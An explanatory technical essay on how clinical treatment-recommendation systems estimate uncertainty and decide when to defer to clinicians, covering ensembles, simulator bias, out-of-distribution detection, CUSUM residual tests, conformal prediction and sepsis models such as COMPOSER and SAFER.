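$$\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \mathbb{E}_i\left[\mathrm{Var}_\theta(y_i)\right], \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \mathrm{Var}_i\left(\mathbb{E}_\theta[y_i]\right)$$

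This also applies the law of total variance, but groups the predictions by quantile instead of by model. Two quantiles can represent each of Ruth's two models: 6 and 10 for the model with mean 8, and 4 and 8 for the model with mean 6. Each quantile differs by 2 between the models, which gives an epistemic variance of 1. The average quantiles are 5 and 9, which gives an aleatoric variance of 4, as before.

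However, the two groupings can give different answers. Suppose one model predicts a return of exactly 8 and the other predicts 4 or 12 with equal probability. Both means are 8, so the formula that groups by model gives an epistemic variance of 0 and an aleatoric variance of 8. The quantile formula gives 4 for each, because it counts the models' disagreement about risk as epistemic. That seems the better answer for deciding on a handover, since only one of the models predicts a risky course.

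Festor and colleagues checked the estimates in two small grid worlds, where a program moves from square to square towards a goal. In a 7×7 grid with no randomness, they removed almost all the training data for moves from the central square, and epistemic uncertainty rose there. In a 2×6 grid, wind had a 20% chance of pushing the program off a cliff edge. Aleatoric uncertainty was highest where the wind had the most chances to push the program off, and it decreased closer to the goal. Epistemic uncertainty was higher in squares that the program had seldom reached because it kept falling off.

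Epistemic uncertainty was also highest in rarely visited states in Festor and colleagues' sepsis model, which had 752 states and 25 actions. They present the model as a proof of concept in a simplified version of intensive care.

In all these checks, the environment stayed the same after training. If the wind had strengthened from 20% to 60%, neither estimate for any square would have changed, because the formulas use only the state, the action and the learned weights.

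Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, brought physiology into the state. Their cardiovascular model treats the arteries as an electrical circuit with a resistance $R$ and a capacitance $C$, which describe how strongly the vessels resist flow and how easily they stretch. Mean arterial pressure depends on $R$, the volume of blood per heartbeat $SV$, and the heart rate $F$:

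$$P_{\text{mean}} = \frac{SV \cdot F \cdot R}{60}$$

At 80 beats a minute, a volume of 35 mL with a resistance of 1.4 gives about 65 mmHg, as does a volume of 70 mL with a resistance of 0.7. The difference matters because a patient with too little blood in circulation may need fluids, while one whose vessels have relaxed may need vasopressors. Even systolic and diastolic pressure can't distinguish these cases if $C$ also doubles. Nanayakkara and colleagues therefore trained a network to infer these hidden values from the history of measurements and treatments. Training checks whether the equations reproduce the observed pressures and heart rate from the inferred values. They acknowledge that the data don't always determine the hidden values uniquely.

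The policy chooses among nine combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every hour. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, Nanayakkara and colleagues drew 25 bootstrap datasets, trained a distributional network on each, and measured how far the 25 return distributions diverged from a common one. They then gave each treatment a score:

$$\text{score}(s,a) = \beta \cdot \text{softmax}(Q(s,a)) + (1-\beta)\,G(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

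The softmax turns the Q-values into positive numbers that sum to 1, $G$ is the estimated probability that a clinician would choose the treatment, and $u$ is the uncertainty. The user sets the weights $\beta$ and $\lambda$. The score ranks uncertain treatments lower, but some treatment always ranks first, so the system never defers unless its developers add a threshold.

Epistemic uncertainty was higher for patients who died than for survivors. It rose as death approached and fell as survivors neared discharge. It was also higher for patients with few similar cases in the data. The spread of predicted returns, by contrast, narrowed before death because the outcome became more certain. Nanayakkara and colleagues attribute the rise in epistemic uncertainty to fatal cases being rare and varied. A handover rule based on epistemic uncertainty would send many of the sickest patients to clinicians,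 which is sensible.

Their other main finding is that the policy consistently recommended vasopressors in states near death, where clinicians had given them only about 40% of the time. This held even when most of the 25 networks had to agree. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that families sometimes decide to stop aggressive treatment and that the study's data did not include those decisions. All 25 bootstrap datasets lack this information, so agreement among the networks is no evidence that those decisions didn't matter. The researchers do not claim that the policy would improve outcomes.

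### When all the models share an error

Suppose Ruth's two models learn from the same simulator, where her mean return is 8. With unlimited simulated data, both models predict a mean return of 8 and the epistemic variance falls to 0. Now suppose the real Ruth's mean return is 3 because she is exercising, which the simulator doesn't include. The epistemic variance is still 0, since its calculation uses no outcomes from the real Ruth. The aleatoric variance is 4, so the standard deviation is 2 and her true mean is 2.5 standard deviations below the prediction.

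The extra training actually makes the predictions worse. The expected squared error of a model drawn at random from the ensemble is

$$\text{error} = \text{chance variance} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance between models}$$

where the bias is the distance between the ensemble's mean prediction and the truth. If the real returns also have a variance of 4, the error at the start is 4 + 16 + 1 = 21. When both models have converged on 8, it is 4 + 25 + 0 = 29. Over the same period the system's own estimate of total variance drops from 5 to 4.

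*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) argues that epistemic estimates are incomplete even in ordinary supervised learning because they leave out bias, which nobody can calculate without knowing the truth. Its example is an ensemble of networks trained to learn a curve with a steep section. Regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its data too closely, kept the ensemble from reproducing that section. The epistemic estimate stayed low there, and the aleatoric estimate was far too high because it included the networks' systematic error as noise in the data.

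A simulator learned from hospital records could make this mistake. Its developers would see high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty, which Festor and colleagues interpret as a sign that the patient needs close monitoring, when the recommendation would actually be unreliable. A policy network trained only on simulated patients wouldn't produce even the inflated aleatoric estimate, because it never receives the real readings.

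An error shared by all the models can still cause some disagreement among them. *When precision exceeds fidelity* (2026), an analysis of inference with faulty simulators, separates the effect of such an error into a shift in the models' average, which their spread cannot reveal, and a remainder that arises because the models don't all react equally. If a missing mechanism throws off three models by 24, 27 and 30 mg/dL, the average error is 27 mg/dL but the disagreement it adds has a standard deviation of only 2.4 mg/dL, so a system that measured only the spread would capture a small fraction of the error.

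An ensemble's usefulness also depends on which part of the system it covers. Chenreddy and Delage note that epistemic uncertainty can persist in very large datasets if the people who made the decisions avoided certain actions. If clinicians never gave a particular dose in some state, Q-networks trained on the records should therefore disagree about its value, correctly reflecting the missing data. But a policy that trains in a learned simulator can try the same dose 100,000 times, and its Q-networks will then agree about the result even though the simulator was only extrapolating. An ensemble of the simulator's own transition networks would still show the uncertainty. It wouldn't help Ruth at 15:00, however, because her state and dose are both common in the data.

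Disagreement among networks trained on a simulator can sometimes reveal the simulator's errors. *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles* (2025) trained five networks to infer a simulator's parameters from its output, then gave them an observation that the simulator could not explain properly. The networks disagreed far more than they had on ordinary simulated data. This works when the real observation looks unlike anything the simulator produces. Ruth's glucose at 15:30 is 118 and dropping quickly. The networks might disagree about her new state if no simulated patient had such a fall, but they have probably trained on many similar falls, because simulated patients who take too much insulin for a meal have them.

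### Training across many simulators

Developers can avoid relying on one simulator by training on many versions with randomly chosen parameters, a method called domain randomisation. Diabetes simulators suit this well because virtual patients like those of Kwon and colleagues already differ in their parameters.

Randomisation doesn't automatically raise the epistemic estimate. Suppose half the simulated patients have a mean return of 8 and half have 6, and every network trains on all of them. With enough data, each network learns the same mixture, with a mean of 7 and a variance of 5. The difference between patients is then counted in the aleatoric part, and the epistemic part is 0. To keep that difference out of the aleatoric part, developers have to train a separate model for each version of the simulator or estimate which version fits the patient.

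With separate models, randomisation can work as its supporters intend. Adding a third version with a mean return of 3 raises the epistemic variance from 1 to 4.2. Ruth's real mean return is now among the predictions and the system has a reason to defer, but only because somebody included a version that behaves as she does.

The range only has to contain the right behaviour, even if the simulator gets the cause wrong. A simulator without exercise equations can still imitate the effect of a walk if its insulin sensitivity sometimes jumps for an hour, but it is hard to choose how large the jump should be. Suppose a dose lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL at the simulator's nominal sensitivity. If sensitivity varies uniformly between half and one and a half times nominal, the drop is between 25 and 75 mg/dL, with a standard deviation of about 14. That range covers the typical patient in Resalat and colleagues'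 data, but not the nearly fivefold changes that their simulator uses for hard exercise. Extending the range to five times nominal would cover those too, but would raise the standard deviation to 65 mg/dL for every patient at every hour, including patients who are asleep. The system could use recent readings to narrow the range, but it would then miss a sudden change until new readings arrived.

Model versions fitted by varying parameters can also match the data with the wrong parameter values. *ParetoEnsembles.jl* (2026) tested this with a model of blood clotting. It generated data with six of the model's fixed rate constants changed by 30%, then fitted an ensemble that kept the original constants. The ensemble still followed the clotting curves closely because its ten adjustable parameters compensated for much of the error. Its predictions remained fairly accurate in this test, but its parameter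 estimates were further from the true values. The package's documentation concludes that the ensemble captures uncertainty about parameters, but that errors in the model's structure require a larger model or an explicit error term.

### Tests under changed dynamics

Epistemic uncertainty estimates respond to unusual inputs. In *Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the estimates rose steadily as noise in tabular data increased. A change in how patients respond to treatment is harder to detect because the inputs can look normal. In an early study of this problem, *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) altered physical parameters in some standard test environments and corrupted the observations in others. Ensembles performed best among the three uncertainty methods tested,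 but the study did not settle whether another kind of signal would do better.

Mittag and colleagues made that comparison in OOD-RL-Bench, using a simulated lunar lander. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights, then introduced nine kinds of fault into new flights, a third of the way through. Five faults corrupted the recorded observations, and four changed how the lander moved or carried out commands. They measured performance by AUROC, which here is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random moment after the fault than to one from the same stretch of a normal flight. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

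Ensemble disagreement averaged 0.720. The best detector, at 0.874, also used an ensemble of transition networks, but it compared their predictions with the state that followed. At a threshold that caught 95% of the moments after a fault, disagreement would also have flagged 64% of normal moments, compared with 38% for the prediction-error detector. At the 64% rate, a system that made hourly decisions for Ruth would call a clinician about 15 times on a day when nothing was wrong.

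The change in the lander's movement that was hardest to detect took effect only when it fired its main engine, and the best detector scored just 0.636 on it. A patient who responds abnormally to one drug poses a similar problem, since everything looks normal until they receive the drug.

Mittag and colleagues later compared 15 detectors across six environments, including simulated walking robots and a video game, with ten separately trained policies in each. Disagreement scored 0.864, a single network that checked its prediction against the next state scored 0.911, and the ensemble that made the same check scored 0.917. The single network outperformed disagreement with about a fifth of the parameters and raised the alarm sooner, after about 12 steps on average instead of 27.

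The 0.864 probably overstates how well disagreement detects changed dynamics. Only four faults were suitable for all six environments, and three of them distorted the observations, which is the easier case. The fourth was a stuck actuator, where the machine does something other than the recorded command, much like an insulin pump with a leaking infusion set. Disagreement can detect such a fault indirectly, once the fault has pushed the machine into unfamiliar states, but in a patient the harm may have begun by then.

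Even without any change in dynamics, the size of the uncertainty estimate can be badly wrong. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined a learned simulator for a four-legged robot. The simulator's five predictors disagreed more where their errors were larger, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps. But the true value fell within one standard deviation of the prediction only 4.6% of the time, instead of the expected 68%. One reason is that the released software feeds the ensemble's average back to all five predictors at every step, so they can't drift apart as errors build up. Letting each predictor continue from its own predictions raised coverage to 33%.

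A good ranking is useful for deferral because a threshold only needs to separate larger errors from smaller ones. But developers would have to set the threshold from observed errors, and couldn't read the 3.4 mg/dL in Ruth's example as a real margin of error. Singh studied one robot with one way of walking, so the ranking might not hold if the robot itself changed.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found that the ranking can fail too. They studied simulators that compress camera images into a numerical state and predict later states from it, the same basic structure as medDreamer's. Disagreement among five networks was a good guide to the error of a single prediction. But over longer simulated courses, the predicted states tended to drift back towards familiar ones, where the networks agreed, although the true course had gone elsewhere. When the familiar states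 had high rewards, the simulator also overestimated the return. If a medical simulator behaved like this, the predicted course of a deteriorating patient could drift towards a typical recovery while the estimated uncertainty fell. Berger and colleagues describe their evidence for the drift as qualitative, and none of these tests involved patients.

Some researchers already add information from outside the ensemble when they expect the dynamics to change. *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supplements ensemble variance with a separate term for shifts in the transitions, such as a road that becomes slippery in bad weather. *TRIAGE* (2026), a method for robots, uses "epistemic" for the difference between the ensemble's mean prediction and the transition the robot observes. This is not the same as disagreement within the ensemble,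 so a hospital that buys a system with an "epistemic uncertainty alarm" should ask which quantity it computes. At 15:30 the disagreement among Ruth's five networks is 3.4 mg/dL, while the difference between their mean prediction and her sensor reading is 27 mg/dL.

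## Comparing the simulator's predictions with the patient's response

Detecting a faulty simulator requires data from the real patient, such as the sensor reading used to calculate Ruth's gap of 27 mg/dL. How much the data can reveal about the simulator depends on whether they include only her current state or also her response to treatment.

### Checking for unfamiliar patients

An out-of-distribution detector scores how much a new patient differs from the training data, and the system defers when the score exceeds a threshold. One simple score is the distance to the *k*-th nearest training example. With *k* = 5, Ruth's score is low if the fifth-nearest example is almost identical to her. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), a benchmark on medical records, covers seven detectors that learn how densely the training data fill each region of possible measurements, and 17 that attach to a trained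 classifier and score its output or its internal representation of the patient.

Hospitals have good reasons to compare the simulator's predictions with the patient's response. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (2021) says that changes in demographics, treatment protocols and data collection can cause models to fail after deployment, and warns that detectors often miss atypical patients. *Trust Issues* (2020) found that uncertainty estimates, including those from ensembles, did not reliably detect out-of-distribution cases in tabular medical data.

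Newer detectors are more sensitive, so they can raise alarms about shifts that don't make predictions less accurate. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes one for networks that make predictions from tables of data. The detector briefly retrains the last part of the network to contradict the network's original predictions on a new batch of cases while staying accurate on a set of known cases. This is easier when the new cases are unfamiliar, so the network's remaining error on the known cases serves as the score. In one test with data on hospital readmissions of diabetes patients, the detector raised an alarm on every shifted batch, although the shift did not make the network less accurate.

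Nguyen and colleagues then also required the network's confidence to drop before an alarm was raised. Across the harmless shifts, the share of batches that correctly raised no alarm rose from 50% to 83%, while detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%. This trade-off is worthwhile on a hospital ward, where every unnecessary handover takes up a clinician's time.

Neither check would help Ruth at 15:00. The probability of seeing a state $s$, a treatment $a$ and a next state $s'$ together is

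$$P(s,a,s') = P(s,a)\,P(s'|s,a)$$

An out-of-distribution detector tests the first factor, how common the state and treatment are, but the simulator's mistake about exercise is in the second factor, the response. Ruth's ordinary state gets the same low score whether she is about to rest or walk. In a related result, Nguyen and colleagues prove that a shift reduces accuracy only if it moves cases to where the model makes mistakes, and that no statistic calculated without the true outcomes can determine whether it does.

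### Adding up small errors

A *residual* is the observed value minus the predicted one, $r_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$. Residual-based detectors did best in Mittag and colleagues' benchmarks. Residuals are never zero, even with a perfect simulator, so a test has to separate a real change from ordinary noise.

Suppose Ruth's half-hourly residuals are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL and a mean of zero when the simulator is right. Later, stress hormones from the operation start to raise her glucose, and each reading is on average 8 mg/dL above the prediction. Because each forecast starts from her latest reading, her glucose is rising about 16 mg/dL per hour faster than the simulator predicts.

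The simplest test raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds three standard deviations, here 30 mg/dL, in either direction. Without any bias, this happens in 0.27% of steps, or once in 370, the standard figure given in *An Approach to Statistical Process Control* (2019). With the bias of 8 mg/dL, a random error of more than 22 mg/dL in the same direction is enough to trigger the alarm. This has a probability of about 1.4% per step, so the alarm takes 72 steps on average, or 36 hours.

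A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, is faster because it combines evidence from many steps. Factories have used it since the 1950s to detect small shifts in production. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, give the standard form. With each residual in standard deviations, $z_t = r_t/10$, the upward sum is

$$C_t = \max\left(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k\right)$$

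The allowance $k$ is normally half the shift that the test should detect, so 0.4 for a shift of 0.8. It pulls the sum back towards zero when there is no bias. The test raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold $h$, here 5. Twelve residuals with a mean of 8 could look like this:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
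| Residual (mg/dL) | 12 | −8 | 15 | 6 | −8 | 20 | 9 | 4 | 17 | −1 | 14 | 16 |
| Sum | 0.8 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

The sum crosses the threshold at step 12, although no single residual comes near 30 mg/dL. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay use an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund for the average number of steps to an alarm:

$$\text{steps} \approx \frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166$$

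Here $\Delta$ is the true shift minus the allowance. With the bias, $\Delta = 0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$ and the test detects it after about 12 steps, or 6 hours. Without the bias, $\Delta = -0.4$ and the test gives a false alarm about once every 415 steps, or roughly every nine days. The cumulative test cuts the average delay from 36 hours to 6 at a similar false-alarm rate.

That comparison slightly favors the cumulative test, which monitors only upward errors, while the three-sigma alarm monitors both directions. A single-step alarm for upward errors alone could use a threshold of 28 mg/dL at the same false-alarm rate. It would take about 46 steps, or 23 hours, to trigger, still almost four times as long as the cumulative test.

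A cumulative sum can respond too slowly to a sudden change. Ruth's residual of −27 during the walk adds only 2.7 − 0.4 = 2.3 to a matching downward sum. If the next residual were the same, the sum would be 4.6, and the alarm would not sound until the third residual at 16:30. Her glucose will reach 70 mg/dL at 15:54. The three-sigma alarm also misses the fall at 15:30, because 27 is less than 30. A threshold of 20 mg/dL would catch it immediately, but would produce about 15 false alarms a week if applied in both directions. A sensible design would use a cumulative sum for slow drift and a separate, more sensitive threshold for rapid falls, where delay is most dangerous.

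### Errors that carry over

These delays are correct only if each error is independent of the last, which is rarely true in glucose control. If Ruth digests a meal more slowly than the simulator predicts, several errors in a row will have the same sign, even though the simulator may be right about her insulin response. *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) calculated that the delays can change greatly when part of each error carries over to the next step.

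If half of each error carries over to the next reading, the variance of the summed errors over a long stretch is (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 3 times what it would be if the errors were independent. The sum will then reach 5 by chance much more often than once in 415 steps. *Modified Mixed Exponentially Weighted Moving Average-Cumulative Sum Control Charts for Autocorrelated Process* says the two typical results in industry are incessant false signals and slow responses to real changes.

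Developers can remove the correlation by testing $r_t - 0.5\,r_{t-1}$, but this also halves the bias. The noise now has a standard deviation of 8.7 mg/dL, so the remaining bias of 4 mg/dL is a shift of 0.46 standard deviations, down from 0.8. A cumulative test designed for this smaller shift, with an allowance of 0.23 and a threshold of 7.3, takes about 27 steps (almost 14 hours, instead of 6) to detect it at the original false-alarm rate. More frequent readings help less than one might expect, because errors five minutes apart are usually more alike than errors half an hour apart.

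A digital twin that refitted Ruth's insulin sensitivity every hour, as Chase and colleagues' model does, would soon absorb the stress effect into that estimate. Her residuals would shrink while the estimate drifted, so a monitor for such a twin should test the fitted parameters as well as the residuals.

Some alarms detect real changes that don't matter clinically. *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes* (2025) gives an example from a person with type 1 diabetes. Standard methods took 100 overnight readings as their baseline and later signalled changes, although glucose never stayed at dangerous levels long enough to cause harm. Monitoring residuals instead of raw glucose avoids part of this problem, because a simulator with breakfast as an input also predicts the rise that follows. But an error of 8 mg/dL matters more when Ruth's glucose is 80 than when it is 150, so developers should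 set the allowance according to the size of error that would change the dose.

### Conformal prediction

The three-sigma and cumulative tests require an estimate of how large ordinary errors are. Taking that estimate from the simulator is risky, as Singh's robot study showed. Conformal prediction sets the margin from observed errors and doesn't assume that they follow a normal distribution.

In the split version, developers keep aside $n$ real cases that they did not use for training. For each one they calculate the size of the error, $s_i = |y_i - \hat{y}_i|$, and sort these from smallest to largest. For an interval that should miss at most a share $\alpha$ of new outcomes, the margin is

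$$\hat{q} = s_{(\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil)}$$

and the interval is $\hat{y} \pm \hat{q}$. The brackets $\lceil\ \rceil$ mean rounding up, so the subscript gives a position in the sorted list. Suppose the errors for nine patients are 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 11, 14, 19 and 31 mg/dL and the target is 80% coverage. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth error is 19. With a prediction of 145, Ruth's interval runs from 126 to 164. Her reading of 118 is outside it, which could trigger a handover.

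If the new patient is just like the nine calibration patients, her error is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten errors. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being no larger than the eighth smallest of the other nine. The formula assumes *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the cases would not change their joint probability. The simulator does not have to be accurate, because larger errors on the calibration patients produce wider intervals.

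Conformal prediction can therefore give valid intervals even when the simulator is wrong. An ensemble trained on that simulator cannot do this. But the calibration cases have to be real patients, because calibrating on simulated ones guarantees coverage only for simulated patients. Keeping false alarms rare also requires many calibration cases. To match the three-sigma test's false-alarm rate of 0.27%, developers need at least 370 calibration errors, because with fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list.

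The guarantee holds on average across patients. *Sepsyn-OLCP* (Zhou, Beyah and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for early sepsis prediction, distinguishes this *marginal* coverage from *conditional* coverage, which would hold for each patient's measurements. No method can guarantee conditional coverage without further assumptions. Intervals that contain the outcome for 95% of patients in one group, making up nine-tenths of all patients, and for only 45% of the rest would still have 90% coverage overall. If people recovering from surgery were in that last tenth, Ruth's nominal 90% interval would be more likely to miss her outcome than to contain it.

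Even the average guarantee fails for a new kind of patient. Suppose all nine calibration patients were resting, and the simulator's predictions for walking patients are too high by 27 mg/dL on average, with a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL. An interval of ±19 mg/dL then contains about 21% of the walking patients' readings, not 80%. Readings from the same person are not exchangeable either, because an error at 15:00 makes a similar error at 15:30 more likely.

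### Reweighting and adapting

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a change in the mix of patients. It gives each calibration case a weight equal to the probability of such a patient in the new population divided by the probability in the calibration data. Suppose the three largest errors above, 14, 19 and 31, came from surgical patients, who make up a third of the calibration group and two-thirds of Ruth's ward. Each surgical case then gets a weight of 2, and every other case gets 0.5.

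The six non-surgical cases have a total weight of 3, and the three surgical cases have a total weight of 6. Ruth is also a surgical patient, so the formula adds a weight of 2 for her, making 11. The margin is the error at which the running total of the weights first reaches 8.8, which is 80% of 11. Adding the cases in order of error gives totals of 3, 5, 7 and 9, so the margin rises from 19 to 31. Ruth's interval is now 114 to 176, which includes her reading of 118. The wider interval is more accurate for surgical patients in general, but it is too wide to show the effect of her walk.

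Weighting can correct only the first factor in the earlier equation, $P(s,a)$, and assumes that patients in the same state respond to treatment as before. It cannot make the calibration data represent a walking patient if no calibration patient was walking. The weights must also be estimated, which is difficult when patients like Ruth are rare in the calibration data.

Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about why errors are changing. After each reading it adjusts the miss rate used to calculate the next interval:

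$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\eta$ sets how fast $\alpha_t$ adjusts, and $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the reading fell outside its interval and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.05$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.045 and widens the next interval, while each hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.005. Three misses in a row take $\alpha_t$ from 0.1 to below zero, where the interval becomes infinitely wide. The system then has no useful prediction and should defer.

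Zhou and colleagues use a related approach that sets the interval's width from the most recent cases, without retraining the underlying model.

The adaptive rule brings the long-run miss rate to the 10% target whatever happens to the patient, but after a week of half-hourly readings, the guarantee still allows the rate to be almost 6 percentage points off. The guarantee also doesn't determine when the misses occur. Over 200 readings, 90% coverage permits 20 misses, and with a fixed interval all 20 could happen in a row during ten hours of a serious infection.

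The adaptive version would shorten that run, but it reacts only after the first misses. At half-hour steps, three misses take 90 minutes, and Ruth has only 24. A quiet period can also make misses more likely at the start of a crisis. After 40 hits in a row, $\alpha_t$ has risen from 0.1 to 0.3, so the interval is narrowest just when the patient starts to deteriorate. A hospital should ask for a separate coverage figure for deteriorations, because an average over the whole stay mostly reflects uneventful hours.

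### A sepsis predictor that can abstain

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model that uses conformal methods and is designed to predict sepsis 4 to 48 hours before clinicians suspect it. The researchers trained and tested it on data from 515,720 patients in intensive care units and emergency departments in two American health systems. COMPOSER does not recommend treatments, but its way of abstaining would also work for a system that does.

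Every hour, COMPOSER uses a network to condense the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other data into a numerical representation. It compares this with two reference sets, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. The *p*-value for each set is the share of reference cases at least as unusual as the new one, so 4 cases out of 100 would give a *p*-value of 0.04. When both *p*-values are 0.05 or lower, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no risk score.

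The system made more than 6 million hourly predictions and withheld those it labelled indeterminate, which were roughly 20% of predictions for non-septic patients and 8% for septic patients. In intensive care, the share for non-septic patients was higher, at 25–28%, or about six withheld predictions per patient per day. A median of 1.1% of septic patients had every prediction withheld in the period when a warning would have counted.

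At a threshold of 0.05, COMPOSER rejects far more than 5% of ordinary cases, even at the hospital where it was trained, because its reference sets are not random samples. Shashikumar and colleagues selected them for complete data and accurate predictions, with extra emphasis on not missing sepsis. The threshold is therefore useful for setting how familiar a case must be, but it does not guarantee an error rate.

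On the cases it did score, COMPOSER performed well, with an AUROC between 0.925 and 0.953 across the six groups of patients. In the other health system's intensive care units, it raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, against 0.296 for a standard neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is about 21 false alarms a day instead of 142. Part of the improvement comes from giving less weight to old measurements, which the standard network doesn't do, rather than from abstaining.

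UC San Diego later introduced COMPOSER in two emergency departments. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reports that in-hospital sepsis deaths fell by a relative 17%, as part of a wider effort to improve care. This is encouraging for the whole programme but doesn't isolate the benefit of the indeterminate label. The live version described in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* still used conformal prediction to reject data-entry errors and unfamiliar cases.

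Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how a clinician should handle an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. They suggest sorting indeterminate cases by risk score and amount of missing data, so that the label could come with a recommendation such as ordering more laboratory tests.

The conformal sepsis mortality model in *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor* can return both "survives" and "dies" when it has too little information to rule either out, and it flags these patients for review. They may be familiar patients, whereas COMPOSER abstains when the patient is unfamiliar. Neither tool compares the patient's predicted response to treatment with the actual one, so both could accept Ruth at 15:00.

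### Selecting treatment recommendations

*SAFER* (Shen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal methods to sepsis treatment. It recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, the same grid that the AI Clinician used. It learns from clinicians' past treatments in two large intensive-care databases, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, and uses both clinical notes and measurements. The method labels past treatments as reliable examples if the patient survived and as uncertain ones if the patient died.

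Two parts of the model each assign probabilities to the possible treatments, and one of them trains only on survivors. The uncertainty score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which measures how much they differ. A conformal procedure then releases only some of the recommendations. It limits the *false discovery rate*, here the expected share of released recommendations whose uncertainty score is at or above a chosen cut-off. A hospital could send the withheld recommendations to clinicians.

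SAFER predicted the treatments that surviving patients received with a pooled AUROC of 0.94 across all treatments on both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. The average of the AUROCs for each treatment, which gives rare treatments equal weight, was 0.87 on MIMIC-III and 0.88 on MIMIC-IV. The false discovery rate stayed within its target over 500 repeated experiments, but the share of qualifying recommendations that SAFER could release depended heavily on the cut-off. At the strictest cut-off, 0.1, it released almost no recommendations until Shen and colleagues allowed a false discovery rate of 70%. With looser cut-offs, it could release nearly all qualifying recommendations at a false discovery rate of 10%.

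Shen and colleagues also estimate that SAFER's treatments would have reduced mortality more than those of seven other methods. They calculated this from old records, and no patient received SAFER's advice.

The guarantee is narrower than its name suggests because a "false discovery" is a recommendation with a high uncertainty score, not one that harms the patient. If both parts of the model learned the same mistake from the records, the divergence would be low and the procedure would release the bad recommendation, just as all the models in an ensemble can make the same wrong prediction. The proof also assumes that calibration and new patients come independently from the same population. The experiments met this condition because Shen and colleagues split each database at random, but patients from a different hospital might not.

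### Doses that nobody gave

Residuals also cannot distinguish between simulators that make the same predictions at the doses a patient has received, and better statistics cannot fix this. Suppose Ruth has spent three days on 1 unit of insulin an hour and two simulators both predict her glucose perfectly. In the first, her body's own production raises glucose by 50 mg/dL an hour and the insulin lowers it by 50. In the second, both figures are 25. Both simulators predict steady glucose at this dose, so their residuals are identical.

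Now the policy recommends 2 units an hour. The first simulator predicts that Ruth's glucose will fall by 50 mg/dL an hour, and the second predicts a fall of 25. We can't use three days of tiny residuals to choose between them, and a conformal interval calibrated on the earlier dose would be equally narrow around both predictions. A system can reduce the danger by recording which doses each patient has received and treating any dose outside that range as untested.

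Records from other patients provide limited help if some of those patients received the higher dose. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) applies a basic result of causal inference to digital twins. If some patients did not receive a treatment, even infinitely many records cannot establish how the whole group would have responded to it without further assumptions. Researchers usually assume no hidden confounding, which is seldom a safe assumption in hospital data.

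Patient records can prove a simulator wrong. Cornish and colleagues use real outcomes for the patients who received a treatment and assume the lowest and highest plausible values for everyone else. Suppose 70% of similar patients received a certain dose and had an average glucose of 130 mg/dL, and plausible values range from 80 to 200. If all the patients had received the dose, their average would lie between 0.7 × 130 + 0.3 × 80 = 115 and 0.7 × 130 + 0.3 × 200 = 151. A simulator that predicts an average of 160 must be wrong, regardless of any unrecorded reasons for giving the dose. A prediction of 140 falls within the range, so it may be right or wrong.

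Cornish and colleagues tested Pulse, an open-source simulator of the whole body, against data from 11,094 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III over their first four hours in intensive care. They tested 1,442 hypotheses about Pulse's average responses to fluids and vasopressors, and rejected at least one for each of ten measurements. The rejection rate was highest for chloride (24 of 94 hypotheses), followed by sodium (21 of 94), while for systolic blood pressure it was 2 of 154. Pulse consistently overestimated sodium and glucose and underestimated chloride and skin temperature. Researchers have used Pulse to generate data for training ventilator policies, according to *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026), so its errors could carry over into treatment decisions.

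Comparing Pulse's predictions directly with the records would have been misleading, because the recorded average covers only patients whom clinicians chose to give a particular treatment, while the simulator predicts how everyone in the group would respond to it. In one group of patients, Pulse's bicarbonate values were close to the recorded average but the test rejected them, while in another they were further away and the test could not reject them.

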